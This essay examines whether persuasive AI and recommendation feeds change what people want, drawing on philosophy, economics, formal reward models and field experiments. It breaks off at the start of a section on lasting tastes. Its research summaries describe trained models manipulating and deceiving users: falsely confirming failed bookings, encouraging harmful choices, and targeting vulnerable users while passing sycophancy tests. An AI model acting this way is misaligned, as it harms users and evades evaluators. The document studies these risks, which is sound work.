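# Can persuasive AI change what people want, and what keeps a preference one's own?

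## How preferences differ from beliefs, and how both can change

Preference change means coming to want different things, or to want the same things more or less than before. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied it in connection with upbringing, habit, addiction and advertising. AI researchers took it up because recommendation feeds and chatbots adapt to each user and may change what that user wants in the process. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a field of research on the subject, which they named "Preference Science". Part of their reason was that some researchers hope to make AI safe by having it satisfy human preferences, and that aim gives little guidance if the AI can also change those preferences.

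Changing what people want is different from changing what they think is true. We need this distinction to work out whether persuasive AI changes what people want and, when it does, whether the new want is still their own.

### Belief, desire, preference and value

A belief is a state of mind about how things are, while a desire is about how they should be. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if it matches the world, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. Franklin and colleagues make the same distinction, calling states that describe the world *cognitive* and states that aim to bring something about in it *conative*. Producing an action usually takes both a belief and a desire. In the encyclopedia's example, Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that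 she will be at a party, so we can predict that he will stay away. The prediction fails if he lacks either the desire or the belief.

Desire is hard to define more precisely. Suppose Nora wants tea. She will tend to make some, enjoy the thought of it, and keep thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats only the disposition to act as essential, while a rival theory treats pleasure as central. The disagreement matters for software that can record what people do but has no direct access to what they enjoy.

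A preference is a ranking of one option above another that guides choice. Nora can desire tea without comparing it to anything, but she can only prefer it to something else, such as coffee. Franklin and colleagues report this distinction but then adopt a much wider definition, which counts any mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking as a preference. That definition suits a research programme meant to be comprehensive, but it is less useful for telling one kind of influence from another. A value is a broader and more lasting concern, such as loyalty or achievement, that shapes many preferences. People who share values can still differ in their value priorities, the relative weight they give to each value.

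A woman who means to accept a job offer may then turn it down because she has learned that the job pays badly, or because she has stopped caring much about money. In the first case only a belief has changed, and in the second only what she wants from a job.

Her ranking of this particular job drops in both cases, which causes some confusion in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts both as preference change but separates them by cause, calling the belief-driven kind "doxastic" and the other "valuational". The entry also sets out a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that makes the doxastic kind precise. In this model, the utility of an option is the average value of all the ways the world might be if the person took it, weighted by their probability. New information changes the probabilities, but not how good or bad the person thinks each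 of those possible worlds would be.

It is disputed whether all preference change comes from changes in belief. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices, incomes and information could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, without any change in underlying tastes. If they were right, an AI system could influence people's wants only by informing or misinforming them, and requiring AI to be accurate would solve most of the problem. The encyclopedia entry gives several reasons to doubt them. Appetites vary with hormones and blood sugar, people are bored by things they remember loving as children, and the ordinary idea of self-restraint makes little sense unless a person's motives can change. These reasons aren't conclusive, since a defender can redescribe almost any change of taste as a discovery about what one enjoys. But that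 redescription is less plausible when someone stops caring about money without having learned anything new about it.

### Why a choice does not show which one changed

Economists have a tradition of inferring preferences from behaviour. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this *revealed preference* approach, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, but the idea that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice has recently regained defenders. Beck (2024) argues against this revival in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

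A standard objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Invented numbers for the job offer show how serious the problem is. Suppose the woman's present job is worth 5 to her, and she values the new one only for its pay. The new job is then worth the chance she gives it of paying well, multiplied by how much good pay matters to her.

| | Chance of good pay | Worth of good pay to her | Score of the offer | Score if good pay were certain |
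|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| After learning that it probably pays badly | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| After ceasing to care about money | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

At first she accepts, since 8 is more than 5. After either change she declines, by the same margin. An observer who sees only her decision cannot tell which change occurred. The last column shows a second choice that would distinguish them, because the belief no longer matters in it. With the good pay guaranteed, she takes the job if she had only heard bad news, but still declines if she no longer cares about money.

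In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argued that in economics the same observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers had usually dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations were correct. Manski thought this practice had led to a "crisis of credibility", and concluded that economists needed other data as well as data on choices. Human error adds another unknown. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that no observer can work out both what a person prefers and how rational the person is from behaviour without some prior assumption about what the person ought to do.

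Asking people is the obvious alternative, but they may not answer honestly, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. They may also be bad at putting what they want into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through their choices than through written instructions, and often did not realise which method worked better for them. So choices can be the better guide to what someone prefers at a given moment. But judging an influence depends on knowing why a preference changed, and choices are a poor guide to that.

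### Liking and wanting

We may know that a person wants something more than before without knowing whether they enjoy it more. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews research on addiction, which provides the best evidence that they can separate.

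In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues tested this on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human infants do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of enjoying it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more. In people, too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce reported wanting but do not change liking.

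In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and the evidence is mainly about drugs and food. It does not establish that people scroll through videos the way those volunteers pressed buttons. It supports the narrower conclusion that coming back for more does not prove enjoyment, and that people sometimes come back without being aware of wanting to.

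### Feeds, chatbots and training by reward

That lesson applies to recommender systems, software that chooses and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will click on or watch. Franklin and colleagues describe commercial recommender systems as a form of revealed preference in practice. These systems work from past behaviour, often filling gaps with the behaviour of similar users, and platforms have largely dropped users' own ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. The platforms' goals are also behavioural, such as clicks, purchases and time spent. Such a system can work very well without anyone finding out whether a user watched from interest, from a false belief about what the video contained, or from a drive that brought little pleasure.

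Behaviour can also create preferences. Franklin and colleagues draw on psychological research in which acting a certain way gives people a new taste for it, and they suggest that a feed could set off a loop in which the user watches what it offers, acquires a taste for it, and so watches more. This is a hypothesis, and establishing whether real feeds work this way requires separate evidence.

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. Current ones run on a language model, a large statistical model that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further by reward, in which the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers can also train a recommender system by reward, using clicks or viewing time as the score.

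### The dispute over advertising

The suspicion that sellers create the wants they serve is much older than persuasive AI. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave it its best-known form in *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect* (1958), an extract from his book *The Affluent Society*. He was attacking a standard defence of economic growth, that more goods are worth having because they satisfy more wants. He argued that this defence fails if producing the goods also creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If the demons simply turn up, we should applaud the effort to find him shirts. But if he cultivated them himself, and each shirt stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

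Galbraith called this the dependence effect and thought it worked in two ways. People want what their neighbours have, and producers advertise, on which Americans spent about ten billion dollars in 1956. He took advertising's success as a sign that the wants it creates are not urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. The later edition of *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1998) concludes that a product has zero utility if demand for it would not exist unless someone contrived it.

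The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the conclusion did not follow. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) accepted that people learn almost all their wants from others, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But if learning a want from others made it unimportant, almost everything people want would be unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek did not think his taste for Jane Austen any less important because it was not "original with myself". Schools deliberately try to instil a love of poetry, and few people think the love worthless for that reason.

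Hayek seems clearly right about the origins of wants. Galbraith could answer that he never objected to outside origins as such. He allowed that wants with bizarre or even immoral origins may deserve to be satisfied, and objected only to wants created by the process of satisfying them. But literature also creates wants that it satisfies, so this narrower objection applies to Jane Austen's novels as well as to breakfast cereal. Much like Hayek, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI, treats preference change as natural. It raises concern about large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the AI system's influence, especially if they leave the person worse off.

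Hayek's second argument, that no producer can "determine" what particular consumers want, has aged less well. He reasoned that each producer competes with everyone else for influence, that consumers choose among the offers, and that the example of other people would soon outweigh pressure from a single seller. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, but in 1961 he could treat that as a remote possibility. A personalised feed weakens the protection Hayek saw in other people's example, because the same software selects both the advertisements a person sees and whose example they see. A private conversation with a chatbot may include no other people at all. None of this amounts to determining anyone's wants, though superpersuasion, the supposed ability of AI to change minds far more reliably than the most skilled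 humans can, would come close. Hayek's standard is also very demanding, since a company may profit from shifting the tastes of millions of people slightly in its favour without determining what any of them want.

### The violinist

An invented example can make these distinctions clearer. A woman has played the violin in an amateur orchestra since she left school. Over a year, she loses interest in playing and comes to love pottery. By the end, she has sold the violin and spends her free evenings making pots.

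In one version, a personalised feed caused the change. She used to watch recordings of concerts, but one night she lingered on a clip of someone making a bowl on a potter's wheel. The feed showed her a few more such clips each week until it showed her little else. In another, she talked with a chatbot most evenings about whether practising was still worth it, and the conversations kept returning to how much happier she might be making things with her hands. In the third, a friend offered her a spare place in a pottery class. She went, was bad at it for two months, and found that she would rather be there than at rehearsal.

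Her choices at the end of the year are the same in all three cases, so revealed preference cannot tell them apart, but the other distinctions are more useful. If the chatbot falsely told her that adult players hardly ever improve, and she would buy the violin back on learning the truth, then the conversations changed a belief and left her love of music intact. The feed may have left her reaching for her phone many times a day without much pleasure in what she found there, which would be wanting without much liking. In the case of the class, her beliefs about what pottery is like come from having done it. She may also have what philosophers call second-order desires, which are desires about her own desires, and wish that she still wanted to play.

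Many people will feel that the new love is more her own in the third version than in the other two, but it is harder to say why. Outside influence cannot explain the difference, because the friend's invitation was also an outside influence, and a parent or teacher probably gave her the violin when she was seven and made her practise.

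## Why systems trained to please people can gain by changing them

The friend who invited the violinist to a pottery class had little to gain from her change of heart, but a system trained by reward may gain a great deal by changing its users, even if nobody at the company intends it. If its score comes from people's reactions, it can raise that score by giving people what they already like or by changing them so that they give higher scores. The usual training methods don't distinguish between the two.

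Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out this argument mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They studied when a system's objective creates an influence incentive, meaning that changing the user is part of the best strategy for achieving that objective. They found that several objectives that look reasonable can create one.

### A decision process in which the person can change

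Engineers usually describe training by reward with a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a planning horizon of H steps. The reward function never changes. That is fine for chess, where the rules stay the same, but using a fixed R to represent what a person wants means assuming that the person's wants stay the same too.

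Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. As before, S contains the possible states of the world and A the possible actions. Θ contains the possible mental states θ of the person. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in mental state θ, leads to state s′ and mental state θ′. R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score the person gives that step when in mental state θ. So each mental state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one mental state to another.

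Here, a mental state includes the person's beliefs, moods, preferences and anything else that affects how they judge a step, because people's feedback and choices do not cleanly separate these things. The model therefore does not distinguish a chatbot that earns better ratings by misinforming someone from one that earns them by changing what she cares about.

To say that the system influenced the person, we need something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use a baseline, the course the person's mental states would have taken if the system had done nothing at every step. An objective creates an influence incentive if

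P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | idle) for every optimal policy π*,

where *idle* is the policy of always doing nothing. In words, every way of doing as well as possible on the objective gives the person a different mental history, or at least different odds of one, than leaving the person alone would have.

This definition is deliberately broad, covering both changes that help raise the score and changes that are only side effects of the best policy. It also assumes that doing nothing is an option, which fits a feed poorly because a feed has to put its videos in some order.

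### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The scores he gives depend on whether he is a conspiracy theorist or in his natural state when he judges.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
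|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first push scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and each later push scores +100 because the new Bob does. Over H steps, constant pushing scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), while doing nothing scores 10H. With a horizon of two steps, pushing scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. With three steps it is 100 against 30, and with ten it is 800 against 100. For any horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even if nobody told the system to spread conspiracy theories.

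A defender of this objective could reply that the scores must be wrong, because if the original Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first push at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues answer that he would then be setting his score strategically, to outweigh his later self's scores over however many steps the system plans. The later Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other, which is disputed.

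In another example, which is harder to dismiss, both versions of a person want the system to leave them alone, but the changed version gives higher scores for everything. The original person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for a push, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Over two steps, leaving the person alone earns 5 + 5 = 10. Pushing once, which changes the person, and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. The objective therefore favours influence that neither version wants, only because the changed person is easier to please.

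But we can't judge from the arithmetic alone whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet many people will think the trainer helps Diana and the feed harms Bob. Others will think the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone.

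### Letting a different self keep score

If the problem is that the converted Bob judges his own conversion, the obvious remedy is to choose a different judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some designed to prevent influence. The four that matter most for current training methods are satisfaction at each moment, at the end, at the next step only, and as judged by the person's initial preferences.

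They test these objectives on two more cases. The first is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek wants above all to be a poet but does not pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate living as a poet. The second case is a feed that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores better at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed and less satisfied later. The table gives the best policy under each objective. The first three rows are for a system that plans several steps ahead.

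| What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | The feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows mostly news |
| Satisfaction at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step, then stops | Shows news |
| Satisfaction by initial preferences | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Keeps encouraging him | Shows clickbait throughout |
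| Satisfaction at the next step only | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Encourages him | Shows clickbait until the user is disillusioned |

If engineers train a recommender system by reward over long periods, it learns roughly to maximize the user's moment-by-moment satisfaction, since each click reflects his preferences at that moment. This serves Derek, who would be miserable at every step as a poet, but it serves Bob badly.

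Judging by the final self makes things worse for Bob, even though people often see things more clearly in hindsight. The original Bob's preferences no longer count, so even the first push scores +100 and the system gains by converting him even with a horizon of a single step. Derek's assistant keeps him writing and then stops just before the verdict, so his old ambition returns and he looks back on the poetry with approval.

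Carroll and colleagues think that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. The rater judges an answer after reading all of it, and by then flattery, a confident tone or the omission of awkward facts may already have swayed them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison applies the model loosely, because it treats the rater's mind as changing with every word. The training rewards influence over the rater, who may never be a user.

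Judging the system by people's initial preferences looks safest, since it then gets no reward for persuading anyone to want something new. That works if Bob still has his original views when the system learns what he wants. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he drifts back to his old views, it will push him towards conspiracy theories again. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will probably want to stay as he has been kept. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a patient who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

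In Derek's case, the assistant serves his initial preferences by making him a poet, but this changes his preferences so that he hates being one. The assistant then keeps encouraging him, although he loses 10 points a step by his new preferences. So an objective that ignores every later change of mind can still make it worthwhile to cause one. Derek's loss could be arbitrarily large, because the objective doesn't count it.

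Looking only one step ahead protects the original Bob, because conversion hurts before it pays. It fails with clickbait, where the pleasure comes first.

Real training methods match these objectives only under generous assumptions. Carroll and colleagues assume, for example, that the system can work out the mental state of whoever is giving feedback, and that people in the same mental state change in the same ways. Without such assumptions, a system learns from a mix of judgements by different people at different times. They argue informally that this mix would probably create incentives to influence people too, but that these would be much harder to analyse.

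### How far ahead the system plans

Whether the best policy changes Bob depends on the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for systems scored on a person's satisfaction at each moment. The person has two possible mental states, starting in one and moving permanently to the other if the system takes a certain action. The world has a finite number of states, and nothing happens by chance. If the system can earn even a slightly higher long-run average score per step after the change than the best it can earn without ever changing the person, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person.

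In the proof, the system loses points once by changing someone, then gains points at every step afterwards. If a change loses 1,000 points and then brings in one extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the same reasoning applies to his case.

The theorem is proven, but whether it applies to a given product depends on its assumptions. The most important is that the changed user really is more rewarding on average. The theorem also assumes that distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. A system that gave distant rewards much less weight might never make up for the reward it lost while changing the user.

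Keeping horizons short is only a partial remedy. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes influence that requires giving up some reward less worthwhile. But it also hides long-term harm from the system, as with clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and tests supported the idea. They warn, using a hypothetical case, that a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted. In another case they construct, the satisfaction from influence falls by one point a step, and influencing the person is the best policy only for horizons of six to fifteen steps.

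It is also hard to know how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video according to how long it expected the viewer to keep watching in that session. Although the software picked one video at a time, its estimates came from sessions in which earlier versions had also chosen the videos that followed. Each round of retraining can then improve on the last, and Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough estimates, the process ends up at the policy a long-term planner would choose. Real estimates are less accurate, users and videos keep changing, and platforms reorder the results for variety. In 2024 nobody had measured how much difference these factors make.

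### Incentives that the training method brings out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found short-sighted systems behaving as if they cared about the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. A recommender's data come from its users. It can predict their clicks better by learning more about them, by changing what interests them, or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. Driving users away changes the user population without any individual having to change.

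Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score, *revealed* if the learning method would pick it up given enough training, and *pursued* if the system does it. An incentive can be present for years without effect until a change in the training method reveals it.

They tested this with a simple game in which an agent can defect or cooperate at each step. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a whole point at the next step. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice that brings more reward later, such as changing a user, so it isn't necessarily good behaviour. A learner designed to maximise only its immediate reward should defect every time, and ordinary learners nearly always did.

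The researchers then added an outer layer of training without changing the scoring rule. This layer runs many copies of the learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to do better later, so more of them survived, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Even without the outer layer, another common learning method settled at 80 to 90 per cent cooperation in three of five runs.

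They also built a toy news site. Whenever the recommender put a topic at the top, the simulated reader's interest in that topic grew, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top story interested them. Some drift was therefore certain, and they tested whether the outer layer would increase it. With the outer layer, predictions became accurate sooner, and both readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, the outer layer produced more drift above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

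These results don't measure how much real readers change, because the researchers chose the rules by which the simulated readers changed. But they show that inspecting a system's objective is not enough to know which incentives it will act on.

### Making people easier to predict

Ammann takes the point about prediction further in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. A forecaster with no power over events can only learn from past data, but a firm that decides what millions of people see can also steer their behaviour to match its predictions. Ammann argues that such a firm will tend to make people simpler, because simple behaviour is easier to predict and predictable customers are more profitable. Similarly, an AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants could be right every time if it narrowed his tastes until he always asked for a burger and fries,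 but he would have stopped exploring new dishes. Ammann considers a change like this illegitimate if the person has little ability to steer or correct it.

In a reply, a researcher who had worked on preference shifts in recommender systems disputed that the goal is to make users predictable. A system might do better with users whose tastes change constantly, as long as they like nearly anything it offers. Most recommenders, the researcher said, pick the item a user is most likely to engage with right now, and clickbait can get that click while making the user less predictable later. Studies do find that feeds narrow the range of what they recommend, but the researcher considered this an accidental side effect rather than the result of a system planning to change people because doing so serves its objective. The researcher also objected to blaming profit-seeking firms, since even a benevolent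 designer does not know how to specify which changes in a user are acceptable.

The objection about predictability seems right in general. The generous scorer in Carroll and colleagues' example is easier to please but no more predictable. But some systems, such as Krueger and colleagues' news site, are scored on the accuracy of their predictions, and for those a more predictable user is also a more rewarding one. Ammann accepted that current recommenders are mostly short-sighted in the way the reply described, and that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from the economic setting in which firms use them. Ammann added that whether a change is a side effect depends on what we count as part of the system. A company that keeps retraining a recommender for profit rewards it for simplifying people, even if the recommender does not plan to do so.

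### What trained systems have done

Researchers have used language models to study these incentives in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started mainly with a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and these ratings served as the reward over repeated rounds of training.

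Within a few rounds, the model had learned to do harm in all four settings tested. It encouraged people who were tempted by drugs or violence and wanted support. It told customers that failed bookings had gone through. It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

The last setting comes closest to an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. The simulated users who went ahead with the harmful choice enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gained by changing what they chose to do. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, because the harmful choice is always pleasant. In the other settings, the model mostly exploited what users already wanted or could not see. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training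 on approval can lead a model to manipulate users than that it can lead a model to change their preferences lastingly.

In their most worrying result, only 2 per cent of simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

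The remedies tested were disappointing. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from that data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

This study involved no real users, and its largest model was small by the standards of 2026. It also gave no clear support to the idea that longer horizons increase harm. Conversations of up to ten steps led to no significant increase in harm over one or two steps, which Williams and colleagues attributed to unstable training. As some evidence that their results were realistic, they cited a study by Wen and colleagues that did use real people. In that study, training on human ratings made models better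 at convincing the raters that wrong answers were right. But changing what people believe about a particular answer is very different from changing their tastes.

More recent evidence comes from real users of AI companions. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reported that over time people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system scored on repeat use would score well in that case, because repeat use measures how much people seek companionship, not how much they enjoy it. Gausen suspects that training for short-term preferences is part of the problem. However, the finding is about users and does not establish that training led any product to seek this effect.

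Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and sycophancy in existing products as documented cases that fit their theory, but both have other possible explanations. A chatbot may be sycophantic because people flatter each other in the text it first learned from, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much reward training adds. Clickbait can gain a feed clicks and lose it users' trust without changing anything else those users want. To trace a change in users to an influence incentive, researchers would have to show that people's preferences had shifted from their baseline, and that training had favoured the system's behaviour because this shift raised the system's score. Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders trained for long-term engagement had found harmful strategies of this kind.

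## How recommendation feeds affect tastes and attitudes

Nobody can observe what a particular user would have wanted without a feed, but researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups. They have run several such experiments, some with millions of users. Most measured what people watched or listened to, a few measured political opinions, and very few measured taste.

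### The feedback loop

Each time a feed shows an item, the user watches it or scrolls past, and the system uses that response to update its estimate of what the user likes. The new estimate affects what it shows next. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe this process on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The software represents each user's tastes by a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which it calculates from past viewing. When someone opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, then predicts how long the user would watch each one and whether they would like or share it. It combines these predictions into a score, with weights that depend on the company's business goals, and sends the ten or twenty highest-scoring videos to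 the phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

This kind of loop can narrow a feed even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose the violinist always watches 60 per cent of the pottery clips in her feed and 50 per cent of the music clips. A crude system starts with equal numbers of each and, at every update, resets the mix to match the proportions she watched. The ratio of pottery to music grows by a factor of 1.2 each time. After ten updates pottery fills 86 per cent of her feed, and after twenty it fills 97 per cent. Her viewing history would look as if her interest were shifting from music to pottery, although her tastes had not changed.

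Real recommenders are less crude, partly because they also try out items whose appeal is uncertain. Whether they narrow what people consume seems to depend on the system. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites research in which recommendations led individuals to explore more widely but concentrated total demand on fewer items, and other research in which they narrowed individual choices. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) calls the evidence on feedback loops that reinforce preferences "mixed and inconclusive".

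### Availability, habit and taste

A violinist who starts watching more pottery videos may just be choosing from what her feed shows her. If so, she would stop watching them when the feed stopped showing them, and wouldn't miss them. Or she may have formed a habit of opening the app at eleven every night, whatever it shows. Or she may have come to want something different, in which case she would choose pottery over music when both were equally easy to find, and would look for pottery elsewhere if the feed stopped offering it.

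Only this change in what she wants is a change of preference, though a habit might lead to one. Researchers cannot distinguish the three using viewing figures from a running feed. A better test is to remove the recommendations and see what people do, and preferably also to ask them what they like, since a habit can also persist for a while after the recommendations stop.

### What a recommendation does to viewing

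*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Netflix employees, reports the largest experiment on how a title's place on the screen affects viewing. The experiment ran on Netflix for five weeks, with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group's homepage showed more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows or films, in place of a random selection of others. The researchers used the results to check a statistical model they had fitted to the viewing of about two million US users. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the shifts in the experiment.

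According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they will watch it on a given day, though the chance of watching any one of some 7,000 titles is tiny to begin with. Zielnicki and colleagues also compared the users Netflix recommends a title to with average users who get no recommendation for it. The basic effect of exposure accounted for only 6.8 per cent of the difference in viewing. Another 51.3 per cent arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were more likely to watch them anyway, and 41.9 per cent because those people also respond more strongly to the recommendation.

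Netflix's recommender seems to work mainly by finding people who are already receptive. However, the model infers what people like from what they have watched, which earlier recommendations helped determine. A taste that Netflix had encouraged years ago would therefore count in this analysis as the user's own.

The tripling is not evidence of a lasting change in taste. In the model, a recommendation works as a bonus that a title has only while it is on the homepage. The experiment measured what people watched while the homepage was different, not whether users who saw more unscripted shows still wanted them afterwards.

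Part of the effect may also come from changed beliefs rather than changed tastes. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. Recommendations raised viewing by more than exposure alone would explain, and they changed how good users expected the films to be.

### When the recommender changes instead of the user

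People may still behave differently weeks after an intervention has ended even if it didn't change them. Luo and colleagues found a case in which the software had probably changed instead.

In spring 2022 the Chinese platform ran a week-long campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the system raised these videos' scores between one and five in the morning until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

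The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Total use remained about 1 per cent higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning more about some users' tastes. It had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, though they would have enjoyed them, so it had little data to correct its predictions. The campaign showed them one, they responded, and the system adjusted their feeds. In the following weeks, their feeds contained more of the categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games and anime, and less about books and cars. Their viewing of live broadcasts, which this recommender does not select, did not change. If they had simply grown fonder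 of the app, they would probably have watched more of those too.

This explanation is plausible, but some of the results don't fit it well. Only 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. To produce the average effect, late-night use must have nearly doubled among the people who saw a reminder because of the boost. That is a large effect to attribute to one clip of under thirty seconds and its consequences. The share of celebrity videos in the feed later rose by only 0.6 per cent relative to the comparison group, against 3.9 per cent for games. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. Either better matching or a change in the users could explain this, and the researchers did not ask users what they liked.

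Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between the feed and what users already wanted, though some of these users presumably also wanted to sleep. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question whether recommender data contain information about the preferences that matter for a person's welfare. The usual defence of recommenders is that they estimate what users prefer and make them better off by supplying it. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural research and philosophy have since discredited.

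Late-night viewing illustrates their worry. A person can keep watching at three in the morning while wishing they didn't want to, and the viewing log records only the watching. Staying subscribed is also a choice, so it needs the same interpretation as the viewing. A platform could argue that people who were badly served would eventually leave, and Zielnicki and colleagues do take continued subscription as some sign of consumer benefit. But they decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users, because different reasons for watching would have different implications for welfare.

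### Tastes after the recommendations stop

Evidence on whether a taste outlasts the recommendations is thin, and what there is comes mostly from music and podcasts.

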